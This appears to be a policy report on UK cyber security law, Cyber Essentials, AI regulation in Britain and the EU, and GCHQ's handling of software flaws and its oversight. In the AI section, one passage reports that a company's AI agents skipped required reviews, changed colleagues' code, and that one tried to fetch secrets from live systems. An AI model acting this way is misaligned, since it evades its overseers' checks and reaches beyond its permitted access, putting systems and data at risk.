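However, users have to take some steps themselves. Suppose £1 million of the loss came from owners who had reused a password that leaked from another website. No change to the camera's code would make that password secret again. The company could offer passkeys, but the owners would still have to set them up and look after their phones. Similarly, PHP's maintainers could write a patch in October but could not install it on other people's servers. An organization also has to decide for itself which employees get administrator access, and back up its own files.

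Suppliers can still reduce what users have to do to stay secure, and British law already requires this in one case. Since April 2024, it has banned manufacturers from selling internet-connected consumer devices that share the same easily guessed password. A manufacturer can comply by making one change in the factory, which is much easier than persuading a million people to change their passwords.

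### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

Britain's main cyber security law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They cover services such as energy, transport, water and health, and some digital services, including cloud platforms and search engines. Providers must take "appropriate and proportionate" precautions and tell their regulator within 72 hours about incidents that significantly disrupt their services.

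The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). It would extend the Network and Information Systems regulations to large and medium companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and "critical suppliers" whose failure could disrupt the economy or society. A minister told the House of Lords that IT management companies are attractive targets because they have deep access to their customers' systems (Westminster Brief). The Bill would also cover data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the center only for itself. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them (Mondaq,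 *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the organizations it covers to notify their regulator of an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the maximum fine for serious breaches as £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and for lesser ones as £10 million or 2 percent. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million, whereas the limit under the 2018 regulations is £17 million.

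The Bill had not become law by 1 December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming". The Lords had amended it, and MPs debated it again in late November. Companies will not have to comply as soon as it passes, because the government plans to consult on technical thresholds and phase in the duties, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026).

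Several of the attacks officials mention most often hit organizations that the Bill would not regulate directly. It does not cover retailers like M&S or carmakers like Jaguar Land Rover as such, and the version the government introduced left out central departments such as the DWP. It would do more about an attack like the one on Synnovis in 2024, because a regulator could designate a company that tests blood for hospitals as a critical supplier. It could also help when attackers reach a large company through its IT contractor, as they reportedly did at M&S.

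Software makers are the most important gap, given the camera example. Lord Birt proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to cover anyone who creates software for distribution, but ITPro's December summary of the Bill did not mention software makers. He also argued that the Bill covers too few sectors and proposed a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government has so far rejected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A single regulator would make the rules less likely to miss a sector, but it would need to understand hospitals and power grids as well as their current regulators do.

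Ministers have also announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Medium and large companies could still pay but would have to report attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban would make these targets less profitable. That should deter criminals if they believe victims won't pay, though a hospital that loses its records might suffer badly before criminals are convinced. The ban needs legislation and was not in force in early December. Ministers intended to give details later that month in the National Cyber Action Plan, which they had promised for the summer.

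### Cyber Essentials and the codes of practice

Outside the regulated sectors, most of what Keast-Butler asked of businesses is voluntary. The main scheme is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for organizations with five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and defenses against malicious software. The standard certificate relies on the organization's own answers to a questionnaire, and a more expensive version adds technical tests. Some government contracts require a Cyber Essentials certificate.

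techUK reports that certifications rose by almost 20 percent in the year to the NCSC's 2026 review. That is healthy growth from a very low base. The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey found in 2025 that only about 3 percent of businesses followed the scheme, and a fifth more would still be under 4 percent. The government often points to insurance data showing 92 percent fewer claims from organizations with the scheme's protections. Those organizations were probably more careful to begin with, so the certificate may deserve only part of the credit.

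In November 2026 ministers created a £2.4 million fund that takes 75 percent off the price of a first certificate for small firms (techUK). The smallest firms usually paid about £320 for a certificate in 2025. At that price, the fund would subsidise roughly 10,000 certificates in a country with more than a million businesses with employees.

techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there's no excuse* describes the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which the government has asked larger companies to sign. Signatories make security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. The supplier requirement could have the most effect, because a small firm that ignores government advice may still listen to its biggest customer. Enrolment in Early Warning, which tells organizations about signs of trouble on their networks, rose by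 52 percent in the year.

Software makers have a voluntary code too. Under the Software Security Code of Practice, which the government published in May 2025, they should design products securely, issue patches promptly and give customers a year's notice before ending support. A separate code from January 2025 covers AI systems, including how developers should protect models and training data from tampering, and became the basis for an international standard. Both codes describe good practice well, but the camera company in the example could ignore them and keep its £400,000. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, will require makers of most products with digital parts to meet security standards. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027.

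### AI rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no law dedicated to AI, and existing regulators apply existing rules instead. The launch of Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta, is an example. Four regulators told ministers on 16 November that they expected companies to identify the rules that apply before launching such agents and to check again when the agents change. Meta then amended its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the privacy regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). This approach deals with familiar harms such as misleading customers, but none of these regulators is responsible for deciding whether a model is too good at hacking to release.

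A clause that the Lords added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill goes a little further. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, Jack Miller writes in *Cyber security*. He thinks this is too weak, because a company can't lose oversight it never had. His own company, HelmGuard, found its agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems. HelmGuard's defenses stopped that attempt, so there was no incident to report. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

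Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects for nearly the opposite reason, that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Both critics could be right if the power is broad but applies only after something has gone wrong. Either way, the power would be difficult to use on an American company that refused to cooperate.

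The government rejected a stronger proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Ministers answered that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing it. Neither that answer nor Keast-Butler's word "unstoppable" is an argument against cutting off one dangerous system. A practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* is more convincing. Large organizations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down could do more damage than the incident. They would do better to know what each agent can reach and to be able to revoke its access separately. In September, however, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems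 that seriously threaten national security (Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

The European Union regulates the developers themselves. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, a company whose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

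AISI has no comparable powers. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the institute could only wait. Lord Tarassenko's proposed amendments to the Bill would have given AISI statutory powers. But AISI has a strong reputation for technical work, and developers might share less with a testing body that could fine them.

The European rules have gaps too. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover incidents with internal models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It also exempts AI that governments use only for national security. An EU country's equivalent of GCHQ would therefore answer to national law for its own AI, as GCHQ does in Britain.

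### The NCSC on "tech on the cheap"

When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, Horne criticized leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap". In Boston 25 News's account, he said those leaders would have to explain why food was missing from the shelves and the lights were off. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026) quotes him sharing the blame more widely, saying "we may have to explain that we saw the warning signs". The NCSC still gave "tech on the cheap" prominence, blaming it in the summary of *Cyber chief* (2026) for exposing organizations to AI that finds old weaknesses.

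Keast-Butler's message accompanying the review repeated her May appeal for immediate action but addressed it to "every organization" instead of businesses. The wider wording is apt because government departments also skimp on technology. An official review estimated that outdated technology made up 28 percent of central government systems in 2024, and hackers attacked the DWP just over three weeks after her message appeared.

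In the May lecture, Keast-Butler asked businesses to do more without saying why they had done so little. Horne said that they had saved money and escaped the consequences. The economics only partly supports him. If buyers cannot judge quality, paying more does not reliably get them safer software, and an expensive system can still have a serious flaw. His complaint fits best where owners keep running a system after its maker has stopped issuing patches, because they can see that the patches have stopped.

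The practical advice to organizations was to update devices, limit administrator access and back up important files. In the long term, the review would shift more of the work to suppliers. According to techUK, it says people cannot keep up with AI by finding and patching flaws one at a time, so technology should prevent whole classes of flaws. For example, some programming languages stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, which prevents a common kind of attack even when the programmer makes mistakes.

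The NCSC also expects a growing gap between organizations that can afford AI-enabled defenses and those with old systems and little money, which will become more attractive targets. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, which should narrow the gap somewhat. For comparison, one attack cost M&S about £300 million in profit.

### The flaws that GCHQ keeps secret

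GCHQ asks everyone else to fix software flaws, but some unfixed flaws are useful to it. Its spies and the National Cyber Force break into the computers of hostile states and criminals, and a flaw unknown to the software's maker can be the best way to do this. If GCHQ reports the flaw, the maker will issue a patch and the agency may lose its access, but if it doesn't, British hospitals and companies that use the same software remain exposed.

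*The Equities Process* (2018) describes how GCHQ makes this choice. By default, GCHQ tells the maker about the flaw. When someone wants to keep a flaw secret for intelligence purposes, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, reviews the case. If the experts cannot agree, the case goes to a board with members from other parts of government, and the hardest cases can reach a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC. The reviewers weigh how valuable the flaw is for operations, whether GCHQ could get the same information another way, how many people in Britain use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether a patch is feasible. They review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

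Some flaws never enter the process, including those a foreign partner has already assessed and shared, and those in products their makers no longer support. The second exception is understandable, because nobody may be left to write a patch. But much of Britain's critical infrastructure runs on unsupported products, and owners who knew of a flaw could at least disconnect the affected systems.

Critics of keeping flaws secret usually cite the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. Someone stole the tool and published it, and North Korean hackers used it in malware that spread worldwide and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, so the hospitals' slow updates were also to blame. The process for deciding whether to disclose flaws has also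 worked as intended. In 2019 the NCSC reported another serious Windows flaw, later known as BlueKeep, and Microsoft patched it before any large attack.

AI makes it harder to justify keeping flaws secret. If AI raised the weekly chance that someone else finds a flaw from 1 percent to 10, the same invented odds as in the patching race, GCHQ's chance of still being the only one to know about it after a year would fall from about 59 percent to less than half of one percent. With a yearly review, GCHQ could easily keep a flaw secret for months after a hostile agency had found it. Two security teams found the PHP flaw eight days apart, which shows that different groups do find the same flaw at around the same time.

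The number of flaws will also rise. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems (techUK). The government can simply fix flaws in its own programs. Flaws in shared open-source components are harder to decide about, and a panel of experts that discusses them one at a time could fall behind, as volunteer maintainers have. GCHQ could deal with this by reporting every flaw that AI finds unless someone makes a case against doing so within a few days.

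### Who oversees GCHQ

Several bodies check what GCHQ does. The agency usually needs a warrant signed by a minister, normally the foreign secretary, and approved by a judge to intercept communications or hack into equipment. This is known as the double lock. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how GCHQ uses its powers and also oversees the process for disclosing flaws. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from the public. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines policy, spending and some past operations in private, and publishes reports after the government has removed secret material.

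Keast-Butler said that "everything we do is legal, responsible and proportionate", but in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former bulk interception system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, partly because no independent body authorized the warrants. The Court did not forbid bulk interception, and the government had already introduced the double lock by then. Officials take this as evidence that the safeguards now work. Campaigners reply that the system changed only after Edward Snowden leaked NSA and GCHQ documents in 2013, so the public should not have to rely on assurances.

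AI has raised a newer dispute over the agencies' use of personal data. Since 2024 they have had lighter rules for large sets of personal data in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy", such as public records. Privacy campaigners consider the test vague and argue that people who post something online do not expect a spy agency to collect it and analyze it with everything else about them. The government replies that the old rules slowed the agencies down in getting ordinary data to train AI, and that a judge still has to approve the categories of data. The judge's approval is a real safeguard for data such as a company register, but it protects people less when AI can combine many such records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

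Government and business also disagree about encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for online backups, after the Home Office reportedly ordered it to provide access. The government would not confirm the order but said the police and agencies need such powers, with warrants, against terrorists and child abusers. GCHQ did not issue the order, but such demands are in tension with the appeal to "hardwire" security into technology, because security engineers widely believe that criminals and foreign spies could also exploit any access built for the police.

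The overseers also need enough people and technical knowledge to follow what GCHQ does with AI. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a panel of technology advisers, but Lord Beamish, chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee, warned in 2025 that the committee might have to close for lack of funds. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ made commitments on fairness, accountability and privacy. The public cannot check whether GCHQ has kept them, and a small parliamentary committee would struggle to do so on the public's behalf.
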